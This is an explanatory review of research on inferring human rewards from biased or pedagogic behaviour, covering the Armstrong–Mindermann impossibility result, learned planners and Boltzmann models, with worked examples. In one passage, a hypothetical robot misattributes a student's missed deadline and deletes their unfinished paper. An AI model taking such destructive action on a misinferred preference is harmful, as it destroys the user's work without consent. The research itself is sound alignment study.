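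They did not identify these departures, but the earlier experiments on teaching suggest some candidates. People swerved to signal that they were now heading straight for a goal, a behaviour that the 2016 model of showing did not predict. In a different task, teachers chose examples for learners who would consider only simple rules. A pedagogic robot whose model leaves out such habits may mistake a meaningless move for a signal, or miss a signal that a person would recognise.

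Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pedagogic robot by giving it a more accurate model of teachers. The step-by-step mixture predicted the teachers' moves far better than the pure pedagogic model, but the robot was no more accurate than before when it used the mixture to interpret the real demonstrations.

### Predicting behaviour and inferring rewards

How can a much better model of people's behaviour fail to improve the inference? Milli and Dragan's answer is that predicting behaviour and inferring rewards are different tasks. They define two scores for a human model m, given data in which each action x_i comes with the true reward θ_i. The predictive likelihood measures how probable the model makes the actions, given the rewards:

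L_X(m) = Π_i m(x_i|θ_i)

The inferential likelihood measures how probable the true rewards are once a robot has used the model to interpret the actions:

L_Θ(m) = Π_i [ m(x_i|θ_i) p(θ_i) / Σ_θ m(x_i|θ) p(θ) ]

A small example shows that the two scores can disagree. There are two possible rewards, θ1 and θ2, to which the robot gives equal prior probability, and three possible actions. The data contain nine items. Under θ1, people chose x1 twice and x2 once. Under θ2, they chose x2 twice and x3 four times. Two models make these predictions:

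| Reward | Model | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ1 | Both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| θ2 | First model | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| θ2 | Second model | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The first model matches the observed frequencies exactly, while the second swaps the frequencies of x2 and x3 under θ2. Multiplying the probabilities of all nine items gives a predictive likelihood of (2/3)^6 × (1/3)^3 for the first model and (2/3)^4 × (1/3)^5 for the second, so the first model's likelihood is four times as high.

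Only x2 matters for inference, because under both models x1 and x3 each identify the reward with certainty. The first model gives x2 the same probability under both rewards, so a robot that sees x2 gives each reward a probability of 1/2. There are three such items, so the inferential likelihood is (1/2)^3, or 1/8. Under the second model, the robot gives θ1 a probability of 1/3 and θ2 a probability of 2/3. One of the three items came from θ1 and two came from θ2, so the inferential likelihood is 1/3 × (2/3)^2, or 4/27. This is about 0.148, compared with 0.125 for the first model, so the second model is better for inferring the reward even though it predicts less well.

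The paper prints the second model's score as (1/3)(2/3)^3, but the exponent should be 2. The printed score is about 0.099, which is less than 1/8 and would contradict the claim that the example is meant to prove. The claim holds with an exponent of 2.

The example works because the robot's prior is wrong for these data. Six of the nine items came from θ2, but the robot considers the two rewards equally likely. The second model's mistake happens to push the robot towards θ2, which compensates for the prior. If the robot instead started with probabilities of 1/3 for θ1 and 2/3 for θ2, the first model, which predicts better, would also be better at inference, with an inferential likelihood of 4/27 (about 0.148) compared with 16/125 (0.128) for the second.

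This limits what the example can explain about the experiment. In the tile game, every player had one round with each of the eight rewards, so the robots' equal priors were correct. But the two scores can disagree even with a correct prior if neither model is perfect.

Suppose a person is equally likely to want the left or the right of two goals. Whichever they want, they stand still 80% of the time, step towards the goal 15% of the time and step away from it 5% of the time. One model correctly assigns an 80% probability to standing still, but assigns 10% to a step in each direction, whatever the goal. Another model assigns only 40% to standing still, 45% to a step towards the goal and 15% to a step away from it. The first model predicts the person's actions better, giving them a geometric average probability of 53%, compared with 39% for the second. Yet a robot that uses the first model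 can never learn anything about the goal. A robot that uses the second and sees one step to the left correctly infers a 75% probability that the person wants the left goal.

Inference depends on how the probability of an action changes from one reward to another. A model can predict much more accurately by capturing behaviour that is the same under every reward, such as pausing, but this doesn't help the robot infer the reward. Steinhardt and Evans had made a related point with the example of a person who does a boring job for 99 days, in which the model that predicted better had the wrong goal. Here both models contain the right goals, and the problem comes only from which features of behaviour they get right.

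A designer could instead choose the model with the highest inferential likelihood. Milli and Dragan mention this option but warn that the optimisation is much harder. Scoring a model on inference requires the probability of each demonstration under every candidate reward, because the denominator in Bayes' rule sums over all of them, whereas scoring it on prediction requires only the probability under the true reward. This is manageable with eight rewards, but a realistic task may have infinitely many. Both scores also require demonstrations whose true rewards are known, which a robot will not have for the tasks it is trying to learn.

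### Learners that gain from expecting a teacher

Other studies have found that learners do benefit from expecting to be taught. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2019) asked how few demonstrations a perfect teacher would need. Each demonstration of optimal behaviour rules out the rewards under which it would not have been optimal. Their teaching algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), repeatedly picks the demonstration that rules out the most remaining rewards, and stops when every reward left would lead to the teacher's own policy. On random nine-by-nine grids with eight features, SCOT needed an average of about 17 single moves. A learner that had seen only these moves acted wrongly in fewer than 1% of the cells.

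Brown and Niekum then built a learner for such a teacher. Ordinary Bayesian IRL asks how probable each move would be under a candidate reward. Their version, Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL (BIO-IRL), also asks whether someone teaching that reward would have chosen this set of demonstrations:

P(D|R) ∝ exp(−λ × gap(D,R)) × Π P(a|s,R)

The gap is the difference in informativeness between the actual demonstrations D and a set of the same size that SCOT would choose to teach R. The weight λ is the learner's confidence that the demonstrator is teaching it, and at λ = 0 the method reduces to ordinary Bayesian IRL.

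One of their examples is a row of states coloured orange, white or black. After a single demonstration, several policies remain possible, and ordinary Bayesian IRL assigns them equal probability. BIO-IRL favours the rewards under which orange and black are equally good and both better than white, because if black had been best, the teacher would have started at the far left and walked all the way to the right. In a second test, a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, BIO-IRL learned more than ordinary Bayesian IRL from the same number of demonstrations, over 50 randomly drawn rewards.

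SCOT generated the demonstrations in the sorting test, and BIO-IRL assumes a teacher who uses SCOT, so its model of the teacher was exactly right. The same was true in Milli and Dragan's own simulations, where the pedagogic robot also won. The test shows how much information a learner can extract when its model of the teacher is correct, but not that the same learner would benefit from people, who teach differently. SCOT never repeats a demonstration, because a repeat rules out nothing new, whereas the human teachers in the tile game often went back over the same tiles. BIO-IRL also drew its conclusion about the black states from the absence of a demonstration. If a person left that demonstration out because they hadn't thought of starting at the far left, BIO-IRL would draw the wrong conclusion and an ordinary learner would stay undecided.

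In Caselles-Dupré and colleagues' experiment with simulated robot arms, the pragmatic learner did better than the literal learner even with the "naive" teacher, which was not trying to teach. With 500 demonstrations per goal, the pragmatic learner identified the naive teacher's goal 76% of the time, compared with 69% for the literal learner. With the pedagogical teacher, the figures were 82% and 79%. This seems to be a counterexample, but an expectation of teaching can't be the cause, because the gain was larger with the naive teacher. The pragmatic learner interpreted demonstrations based on what it would have done itself, which works well when the teacher has the same kind of arm and has learned by a similar method, as it had here. During training, the teacher also told the learner whether each guess was right. A robot watching a person usually has neither a teacher so similar to itself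 nor this feedback.

The most relevant positive evidence comes from people who watched the tile demonstrations. As described earlier, being told that the demonstrator was teaching improved these observers' accuracy less than real teaching did. For someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time, being told this would raise accuracy to about 73%, and real teaching would raise it to about 78%. But Ho and colleagues found that the two raised confidence by similar amounts, 3.6 points for being told and 3.3 for real teaching on a scale from 0 to 100.

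In 2020, Ho and colleagues also gave the human demonstrations to a literal and a pragmatic computer model. They report the same pattern as in the human observers, with a large benefit from real teaching and a small one from expecting it. This appears to conflict with Milli and Dragan's finding for the same game, but the two analyses used different measures. Ho and colleagues scored the probability that each model assigned to the right answer for each colour, whereas Milli and Dragan counted a guess as correct only if all three colours were right. The difference Milli and Dragan found was small and not significant, so a different measure could easily reverse it.

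Ho and colleagues tested a third model that inferred both the reward and whether the person was teaching. It gave significantly more weight to teaching when the person had been teaching, so the demonstrations contain some evidence about which kind of human produced them. A robot could use that evidence instead of assuming one kind of human from the start, although Milli and Dragan's results with the mixture model suggest that this may not make its inferences more accurate.

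These results with people all come from one simple game and largely the same demonstrations, so the analyses are not independent tests. They suggest that a learner benefits at most slightly from expecting a human teacher, and more from being taught. In the simulations, the benefit of expecting a teacher can be substantial when the teacher behaves exactly as the learner's model predicts.

Milli and Dragan suggest focusing on the human side instead, by making robots that are easier to teach. They speculate that simpler robots may be better for this. In their model, the pedagogic human chooses each move with a literal learner in mind, so a literal robot is the learner this teacher expects.

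## Learning a person's biases instead of assuming them (2017 to 2022)

A designer who builds a robot for teachers, or for people with false beliefs, has to know in advance how those people depart from perfect planning, and a wrong guess can do harm. The student who allowed two weeks for a paper and missed the deadline underestimated how long the work would take, an error called the planning fallacy. If a robot instead attributes the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting, it may infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. Shah and colleagues point out that the robot might then delete the unfinished paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

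People have too many biases for a designer to list them all, so an obvious alternative is to learn them from data. The robot would then have to infer both the reward and the planner from a person's behaviour. The planner is the function that turns a reward and an environment into actions, and it includes the person's biases.

### Any behaviour fits any reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that behaviour alone cannot determine the reward if the planner is unknown. This is the general result mentioned in earlier sections, which was published at a conference in 2018. Shah and colleagues also credit a 2015 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

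To make the robot's task as easy as possible, the proof assumes that the robot already knows the person's whole policy π and has nothing more to learn by watching. A planner p and a reward R are compatible with the policy if p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward, there is a compatible planner, such as the one that outputs π whatever reward it receives.

Suppose a person turns left towards a café every morning. The sensible explanation is that they like coffee and plan well enough to get it, but these explanations fit just as well:

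- The person wants nothing (the reward is zero everywhere) and follows a fixed routine.
- The person earns a point for every action in their policy, whatever it leads to, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person loses a point for every action in their policy, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.
- The person hates coffee and plans perfectly in reverse, always choosing what is worst for them.

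A robot that accepted the zero reward would have no reason to do anything. One that thought the person was rewarded for following their policy would copy them, mistakes included, and one that thought they were penalized for following it would avoid whatever they do. A robot that accepted the reverse planner would keep coffee away from someone who loves it.

The reverse planner is one case of a general construction. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of any planner p by −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so a person who maximises a reward behaves exactly like one who minimises the opposite reward, and no observation in any environment can distinguish the two.

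A robot that can't rule out any reward could do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is how far a policy's return falls short of the best possible. Whatever policy the robot follows, its regret under some reward is at least half the highest regret that any policy could have under any reward.

### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

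The usual way out of such a result is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. A coffee-hater who plans in reverse seems far-fetched, so one might expect a preference for simplicity to rule that out. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object, its Kolmogorov complexity, and reason as follows:

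1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can compute the policy by running the planner on the reward, which takes very little extra code. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. The first three explanations in the list each consist of the policy plus a few lines of code. None of them can therefore be much more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

This argument assumes a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as adding a minus sign take little code. A language designed to favor the sensible explanation could express it in a single character.

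A robot that prefers simple explanations will thus rank all three near the top. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that it will rank the sensible explanation lower. A sensible planner has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, both between and within cultures, so any explanation must include choices that the policy does not settle. Finally, despite centuries of trying, nobody has found a simple procedure for inferring what people want from how they behave.

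These points show that the sensible explanation is complex, but the argument requires it to be more complex than the simplest program for the policy. If people's behaviour comes from wants that pass through biases, describing those wants and biases might be the shortest way to generate it, however long that description is.

The problem of the opposite reward remains even if the conjecture is false. Two minus signs turn the sensible explanation into its reverse, so the two have almost the same complexity. A small difference could still matter, because under the usual simplicity prior each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, and ten bits would make one about 1,000 times as likely as the other. But the difference depends on the programming language used to measure complexity, and nothing guarantees that the right explanation is the simpler one.

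Armstrong and Mindermann considered other versions of the principle. Penalising slow programs doesn't remove the explanation in which the person wants nothing, because a planner that follows a fixed policy takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone doesn't remove it either, since a reward of zero is the simplest possible. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the first three explanations, but a mixture that used one of them in some states and another in the rest could still meet the requirement.

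### Assumptions that might be enough

People routinely work out what others want and often agree about when someone is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope a robot given a few of them could infer the rest from enough data.

Examining the decision-maker's algorithm could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want to win his money or to flatter him by losing, and here the two rewards are exact opposites. If her algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is high, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's confidence and calls when she will probably lose, she wants to flatter him. Reading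 the algorithm this way requires an assumption about what its variables stand for, which is much harder to justify for a brain than for a labelled program.

In a later talk, Armstrong concluded that a robot needs at least some supervision, meaning information about preferences that comes from people rather than from observed behaviour. He hoped that a modest set of assumptions would let a robot use the large psychology literature on biases, and that perhaps the first 2% of the work would be the hardest.

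Shah and colleagues tested whether weak assumptions are enough in practice. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, so one planner has to explain all the person's behaviour. This assumption still allows the reverse planner, so they added another, either that the robot knows the person's reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

### A planner that can be trained

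To learn a planner, a robot needs a trainable model that can represent many ways of planning. Shah and colleagues used a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure follows a standard planning algorithm.

Value iteration finds the best policy by repeatedly applying the Bellman equation. Each round computes the value of every action from the current values of the states it could lead to, then sets each state's value to that of its best action. On a grid, a move can lead only to nearby squares, so the expected next value is a weighted sum of the neighbours' values, with the same weights everywhere. Convolution, a standard operation in image-recognition networks, computes such sums, and another, max-pooling, takes the largest of several numbers. A value iteration network alternates the two, and Shah and colleagues' version did so for ten rounds.

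Because training sets the network's weights, the network does not have to plan correctly. For example, it can learn to overestimate how often a move succeeds, and will then plan like an overconfident person.

The network f_θ takes a map w and a reward r and outputs a policy. Every step from input to output is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust either the weights θ or the reward to reduce the mismatch with the demonstrated policies π_i:

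L = Σ_i cross-entropy( f_θ(w_i, r_i), π_i )

This allows three kinds of training. The first adjusts θ while holding the rewards fixed, to train the planner. The second adjusts the rewards while holding θ fixed, to infer what the person wants. The third, joint training, adjusts both at once.

Algorithm 1 requires some tasks with known rewards. It trains the planner on those tasks, then freezes it and infers the rewards in the others. Reddy and colleagues used the same two-stage approach to learn false beliefs, and Algorithm 1 extends it to biases in general.

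Algorithm 2 has no known rewards and relies on the person being close to optimal. It works in three stages:

1. Generate random maps and rewards, compute optimal policies for them, and train the planner to imitate those policies.
2. Use this planner to make a first estimate of the rewards behind the person's behaviour.
3. Starting from that planner and those rewards, train both jointly on the person's behaviour.

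The first stage keeps the robot away from explanations such as the reverse planner, because joint training can make small changes to an optimal planner to account for biases but is unlikely to turn it into its opposite. How well this works depends on details such as how long the training lasts. In a December 2020 interview with Daniel Filan, Shah said that initialisation was the first approach that came to mind, and that an explicit penalty for moving away from the optimal planner would probably have been easier to control.

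### Twelve simulated demonstrators

The experiments used random grids of 14 by 14 squares, with walls and seven squares that had a positive or negative reward. Moves sometimes slipped sideways. Shah and colleagues simulated an unbiased demonstrator and five biased ones:

- A naive hyperbolic discounter heads for a large reward but gives in to a smaller one on the way.
- A sophisticated hyperbolic discounter foresees the temptation and takes a longer, more dangerous route to avoid it.
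- A myopic demonstrator plans only a few steps ahead and may never notice the largest reward.
- An overconfident demonstrator underestimates the risk of slipping and walks close to squares with negative rewards.
- An underconfident demonstrator overestimates that risk and makes long detours.

Each of the six came in two versions, one that always chose the action it considered best and one that chose with Boltzmann noise.

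Every learner received 8,000 demonstrations, each a complete policy for one grid. Algorithm 1 received the rewards for 7,000 of them and had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000. Algorithm 2 received all 8,000 without rewards and also simulated 7,000 optimal policies for its first stage.

To score an inferred reward, Shah and colleagues computed the optimal policy for it and measured how much true reward that policy collected, as a percentage of the maximum. An inferred reward could score 100% even if it was wrong about some squares. Shah told Filan that a learner mostly needed to identify the square with the highest reward.

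They compared the two algorithms with learners that assumed a fixed human model, either optimal or Boltzmann-rational. To keep the comparison fair, these learners also used a value iteration network, trained on simulated data from the kind of demonstrator they assumed. The first two columns of figures below are averages over the six demonstrators of each kind:

| Learner | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
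|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes an optimal demonstrator | 87% | 47% | 67.0% |
| Assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator | 75% | 85% | 79.7% |
| Algorithm 1 (some rewards known) | 87% | 92% | 89.5% |
| Algorithm 2 (starts from an optimal planner) | 87% | 86% | 86.4% |
| Algorithm 2 without the optimal start | 3% | 3% | 2.6% |

The last row confirms that the impossibility result matters in practice. Positive and negative rewards roughly balance on these grids, so a policy that optimises a random reward should collect about zero. Without the optimal start, joint training scored 2.6% for each of the twelve demonstrators, about what it would score if the inferred rewards contained no information about what the demonstrator wanted. A variant that alternated between training the planner and training the rewards did no better, at −3.9%.

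### How much of the gain came from learning biases

Both algorithms did better on average than learners that made either fixed assumption. But when the demonstrators acted without noise, the learner that assumed optimality did as well as the two that could learn biases. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because a learner that assumes optimality can still identify the best square if a biased demonstrator eventually reaches it and stays there. Most of these biases changed the demonstrator's route more than its destination, so they reduced this measure of success only slightly.

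Much of the algorithms' advantage therefore came from working with both noisy and noise-free demonstrators. A designer who knew only whether each demonstrator was noisy, and used the Boltzmann assumption for noisy ones and the optimal assumption for the rest, would average 85.7%, less than one point below Algorithm 2.

Algorithm 1 averaged nearly four points more than this designer would, and almost all of the difference came from two demonstrators, the noisy hyperbolic discounters. It scored 98.5% on the naive discounter, compared with 77.3% for the Boltzmann assumption, and 98.8% on the sophisticated one, compared with 74.5%. These two results are the study's best evidence that learning a systematic bias improves reward inference. Algorithm 2 scored only 75.8% and 77.0% on the same demonstrators, so the improvement here depended on knowing some of the rewards.

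Shah told Filan that it was surprising how little the known rewards helped overall. The paper attributes this to Algorithm 1 not starting from an optimal planner, even though most of the demonstrators were close to optimal. It does not report an algorithm that both uses known rewards and starts from an optimal planner.

### Did approximate planning cancel the gain?

According to the paper's abstract, the benefit of learning the planner "is dwarfed by the loss" from using a neural network to plan. The evidence is a comparison with an exact planner, a differentiable version of value iteration that assumes near-optimal behaviour. When the demonstrator was unbiased and noiseless, inference with the exact planner earned 98.1% of the maximum reward, compared with 86.9% for Algorithm 1 and 86.2% for Algorithm 2.

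The 86.2% figure for Algorithm 2 appears to be a mistake. In the paper's full results, that score is for the variant that alternates between training the planner and the rewards. Algorithm 2 as the paper defines it trains them jointly and scored 88.5%, so the loss is somewhat smaller.

A more serious problem is that the chosen demonstrator has no biases to learn and no noise, so the exact planner's assumption about it is correct. Across all twelve demonstrators in the full results, the exact planner averages only 71.9%, well below both learning algorithms and the network that assumed Boltzmann noise.

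The results differed sharply depending on whether the demonstrators were noisy. Without noise, the exact planner averaged about 96%, compared with 87% for the learned planners. The paper's claim is right for these demonstrators, since exact planning gained nine points and learning the biases gained nothing. With noise, exact planning didn't help because the learner's model of the noise was wrong. The exact planner averaged 48%, almost the same as the network that assumed optimality (47%), and scored only 8.7% on the demonstrator whose only fault was noise.

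Real people are noisy, so the second case matters more. An exact planner that expects the right amount of noise might well do better than the learned planners, but the paper doesn't report results for one. The experiments therefore show that a neural network loses about ten points by planning inexactly, but they don't show that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning how a noisy person plans.

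### Good predictions from useless rewards

Shah and colleagues also measured how often each learner's planner and reward together predicted the demonstrator's next action, on grids where the rewards were the same but the walls had moved. A perfect score was impossible because several actions are often equally good.

Joint training without the optimal start predicted behaviour best, with an average accuracy of 69%, compared with 60% for Algorithm 1 and 61% for Algorithm 2, but its inferred rewards were useless. The exact planner predicted worst, at 24%, though without noise its inferred rewards were the best. Milli and Dragan had argued that predicting behaviour and inferring rewards are different tasks. Here, a designer who picked the learner with the most accurate predictions would pick the one that had learned nothing about the rewards.

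Shah and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the study. All the demonstrators were simulated, and no person would provide complete policies for 8,000 maps. The assumption that people plan the same way across tasks is also strong, since they may have rules of thumb for particular tasks. Shah and colleagues recommend a middle ground between learning everything from data and building in what psychologists know about human biases.

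By the time of the interview, Shah had become less interested in the approach and was "not at all convinced that it will matter at all for AGI alignment", the problem of making artificial general intelligence do what people want. Shah still expected AI systems to infer people's preferences, but mostly from sources other than watching people do the task. An AI asked to design a city, for example, could read about urban planning, survey future residents and check its plans with whoever gave the instruction.

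Filan suggested that the large number of human biases might be an argument for the Boltzmann model, because it assumes so little about them. Shah mostly agreed, saying that a human model needs to give every action a reasonable probability and make better actions more likely, and that the Boltzmann model does both. But Shah added that if someone makes the same mistake every time, the model can only explain the mistakes as chance. Such a long run of chance errors is very improbable, so the inferred reward will tend to be one under which the person wanted the result.

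### A prior over habits

In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) proposed a human model that allows for consistent mistakes without specifying them in advance. In their example, a person can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes A four days in a row. Even if it is known that the person's only goal is to get to work quickly, the ordinary Boltzmann model still predicts B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as independent of the earlier ones.

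Laidlaw and Dragan apply the Boltzmann formula to whole policies instead:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

J(π) is the expected return of policy π. A person draws one policy, with a higher J(π) making a policy more likely, and then follows it. Their past actions are therefore evidence about which policy they drew, and the robot can use Bayes' rule to update its predictions.

Suppose, for example, that 70% of people who want the shortest route habitually take B, 20% take A and 10% take C. On any day, people follow their habit 90% of the time and take each of the other two routes 5% of the time. A robot that uses these figures assigns a 22% probability to the person taking A on the first day. It raises this to 75% after seeing the person take A once, and to 90% after four times. A robot that treats the days as independent keeps its estimate at 22% each day.

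This could matter for reward inference. Suppose, with the same numbers, that the robot doesn't know the reward and thinks it equally likely that the person wants the shortest route or enjoys the view along A. Among people who enjoy the view, 70% have a habit of taking A, 20% of taking B and 10% of taking C. After four days of A, a robot that treats the days as independent is 99% sure that the person enjoys the view. A robot that allows for habits is only 78% sure, and more days of A won't change that, because it already knows the person has a habit of taking A. To learn more about the reward, it would have to see the person make different choices.

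Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to this model. The model depends on the assumption that better policies are more likely, which plays the same role as Shah and colleagues' assumption that people are close to optimal. Laidlaw and Dragan recognise that the model may perform poorly for people who are very far from optimal.

### Predicting people in a cooking game

The set of all possible policies is far too large to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution with a neural network that takes the current state and a list of random numbers and outputs action probabilities. Each list stands for one possible person, because the same numbers lead to the same habits throughout the game. Training favours both high returns and variety among the policies. In a small grid where the player walks around an obstacle to pick apples, two random numbers were enough. After training,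 one controlled the player's route out and the other controlled the route back.

They tested the model on Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup, using recordings of real people playing together in three kitchens. Here the list had 1,000 numbers. To predict a player's next move, they sampled 50,000 policies from the trained network, recorded a game with each, and trained a second network on these games to predict each action from the ones before it. This training used no human data, but it required the game's reward.

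The ordinary Boltzmann model predicted people's moves no better than random guessing. The new model used data only from the current game, about three minutes of play, but did almost as well as a model trained to imitate people from a separate set of recorded games. In each kitchen, Laidlaw and Dragan found a situation where a player repeatedly made the same poor move. The new model learned to predict that move, while the Boltzmann model kept predicting a different one.

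An appendix weakens part of this result. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", in which the player does nothing, so a model can score well by predicting inactivity. This is why a version with no information about the reward appeared to do about as well as the best models. Without the "stay" actions, that version predicted poorly and the Boltzmann model improved. The new model still predicted better than the Boltzmann model, but slightly worse than the model trained on human games. These results support modelling people as consistent, though the comparison with random guessing makes the Boltzmann model look worse than it is.

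Laidlaw and Dragan also trained AI partners for the game. Partners that had practised with policies from the new model did better in all three kitchens than those that had practised with a Boltzmann player, although the tests paired them with a program that imitates people. Partners that could remember the other player's earlier moves did about as well as those that could not, so the advantage may have come from practising with many different players rather than from adapting to one player's habits. However, Laidlaw and Dragan note that partners with memory are also harder to train.

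They did not test reward inference, but they expected a model that predicts people better to infer rewards better too, since it can be inverted with Bayes' rule like any other. The calculation with the three routes shows how this could happen. However, Shah and colleagues' most accurate predictor had inferred useless rewards, so the expectation needs a direct test.

*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024), a later proposal, is closer to the ordinary Boltzmann model. It replaces the single rationality coefficient β with a function β(s) that can vary by state. This could describe someone who chooses carefully at a busy junction and carelessly on an empty street. But as long as β(s) is above zero, the best action is the most likely one in every state, so the model can't represent a person who reliably takes the longer route to work.

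## When biased behaviour reveals more than rational behaviour (2021)

Shah and colleagues found a limited benefit from learning people's biases, but their neural network planned imperfectly, so the experiment could not show how much a robot would gain from knowing a bias exactly. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with known biases and gave the robot a perfect model of each bias. The robot often learned more from a biased person than from a rational one, although they had expected it to learn less even with a perfect model.

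### Eight biases from one equation

A rational person in these simulations works out the value of each state with the Bellman equation, which can be written in terms of states as

V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γ V(s′)]

Chan and colleagues created each bias by changing one part of this equation, and gave each a parameter that sets its strength:

| Bias | What changes | How the person plans |
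|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise (β) | The maximum over actions | Usually picks better actions, but not always |
| Illusion of control (n) | The transition probabilities | Overestimates how reliably actions work |
| Optimism or pessimism (ω) | The transition probabilities | Expects good or bad luck |
| Loss aversion (c) | The reward | Gives losses more weight than gains |
| Attention to peaks (α) | The sum of present and future reward | Cares about the best moment, not the total |
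| Heavy discounting (γ) | The discount factor | Gives later rewards too little weight |
| Short horizon (h) | The number of steps planned | Ignores everything after h steps |
| Hyperbolic discounting (k) | The form of discounting | Gives immediate rewards disproportionate weight |

For the illusion of control, the person replaces the real transition probabilities with

T_n(s′|s,a) = T(s′|s,a)^n / Σ_s″ T(s″|s,a)^n

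Suppose that a step goes the intended way 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. A person with n = 2 believes it goes the intended way 97% of the time. A person with n = 1 correctly believes the figure is 80%, and a person with n = 0.1 believes it is only 38%.

An optimist instead gives extra weight to outcomes with a high value:

T_ω(s′|s,a) ∝ T(s′|s,a) exp(ω [R(s,a,s′) + γ V(s′)])

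If two outcomes are equally likely and one is worth one point more, a person with ω = 3.16 believes the better one has a 96% probability. A person with a negative ω is pessimistic.

Loss aversion distorts the reward r but not the person's beliefs. A gain feels like ln(1 + r) and a loss feels like −c ln(1 + |r|). With c = 2, winning 10 points feels like 2.4 and losing 10 feels like −4.8.

Two of these biases are false beliefs about what actions do, like the internal dynamics that Reddy and colleagues estimated from data. Here the robot had to estimate only the person's reward.

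### Inference with the right model

The first experiment used 20 randomly generated environments, each with 10 states and two actions. Each action led to one of two states. Only three states gave a reward, and each of these rewards had four possible values, so there were 4³ = 64 candidate reward functions. The robot watched 3, 15 or 30 steps and calculated its posterior exactly with Bayes' rule.

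Chan and colleagues scored the robot by its log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward. Lower scores are better, and a robot certain of the true reward would score 0. A robot that learned nothing would give each of the 64 candidate rewards a probability of 1/64 and score ln 64, about 4.16. A robot that narrowed the candidates to four equally likely ones, including the true reward, would score about 1.39.

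For every bias except loss aversion, a biased person was more informative than a rational one at one or more strengths of the bias, provided the robot saw enough steps. The advantage grew as the demonstration got longer. After 30 steps, the most informative person was an optimist with ω = 3.16, followed by one with n = 0.1 and then a Boltzmann-rational one with β = 10. Loss aversion may be the exception because it leaves planning intact, so the person behaves exactly like a rational person with a different reward.

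These results are for the best strength of each bias. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse. The strengths were not estimates of how biased real people are. The person with n = 0.1 is listed under "illusion of control" but underestimates their control, thinking that an action's possible outcomes are almost equally likely. The experiment therefore shows that departures from rationality can help inference, but not that typical human ones do.

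### Why a bias can be informative

Suppose a driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, and the robot assigns equal probability to their caring a lot or a little about keeping up their speed. A rational driver merges between two slower cars in either case, so the robot's probabilities stay at 50%, for a log loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. A short-sighted driver also merges if they care little about speed, but if they care a lot, they swerve past the car in front because they see only the immediate gain. A robot with an accurate model of the driver's short-sightedness can then identify the preference with certainty.

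Mutual information measures this difference. It is the amount by which knowing a person's policy π reduces uncertainty about the reward parameters θ:

I(θ; π) = H(θ) − H(θ|π)

H(θ) is the entropy of the prior, which equals the log loss of a robot that has seen nothing. H(θ|π) is the robot's average log loss once it knows the policy. For the rational driver, the mutual information is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0, and for the short-sighted one it is 0.69 − 0 = 0.69, the maximum for two equally likely rewards.

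Chan and colleagues found the same pattern on a five-by-five grid with a hole, two reward squares and 25 candidate rewards. If one square is worth 4 points, a rational person takes a detour around the hole to reach it whether the other square is worth 1 point or nothing. A person who plans five steps ahead goes for the 1 point if the other square has it. Beside the hole, a rational person moves away from it whichever reward is larger, while an optimist reveals which is larger by risking a fall to head for it.

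They then simulated the driving example in more detail. The driver planned three, five or seven steps ahead, carried out the first step and planned again. Four candidate rewards differed in the weight they gave to keeping a target speed, so a robot that learned nothing would have a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. A second robot used a maximum-likelihood method to estimate all the reward's weights. A similarity of 1 means that the estimated weights were in the right proportions, and a return of 1 means that driving by them was as good as the best possible driving:

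| Steps planned | Log loss | Similarity to true weights | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

With seven steps, the driver merged under all four rewards, and the robot learned almost nothing. With three or five, the driver left the road to overtake when the weight on speed was large enough. The log losses follow from how many rewards lead to each action. If two lead to overtaking and two to merging, the robot is always left with two candidates, and its log loss is ln 2, or 0.693. If one leads to overtaking and three to merging, the log loss is 0 a quarter of the time and ln 3 otherwise, which averages 0.824.

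The last column shows that acting on a better estimate of the reward need not earn much more in the same situation. The weights inferred from the seven-step driver were far from the true ones, but driving by them still earned 86% of the possible return. The maximum-likelihood search also started from the true weights, which a real robot could not do.

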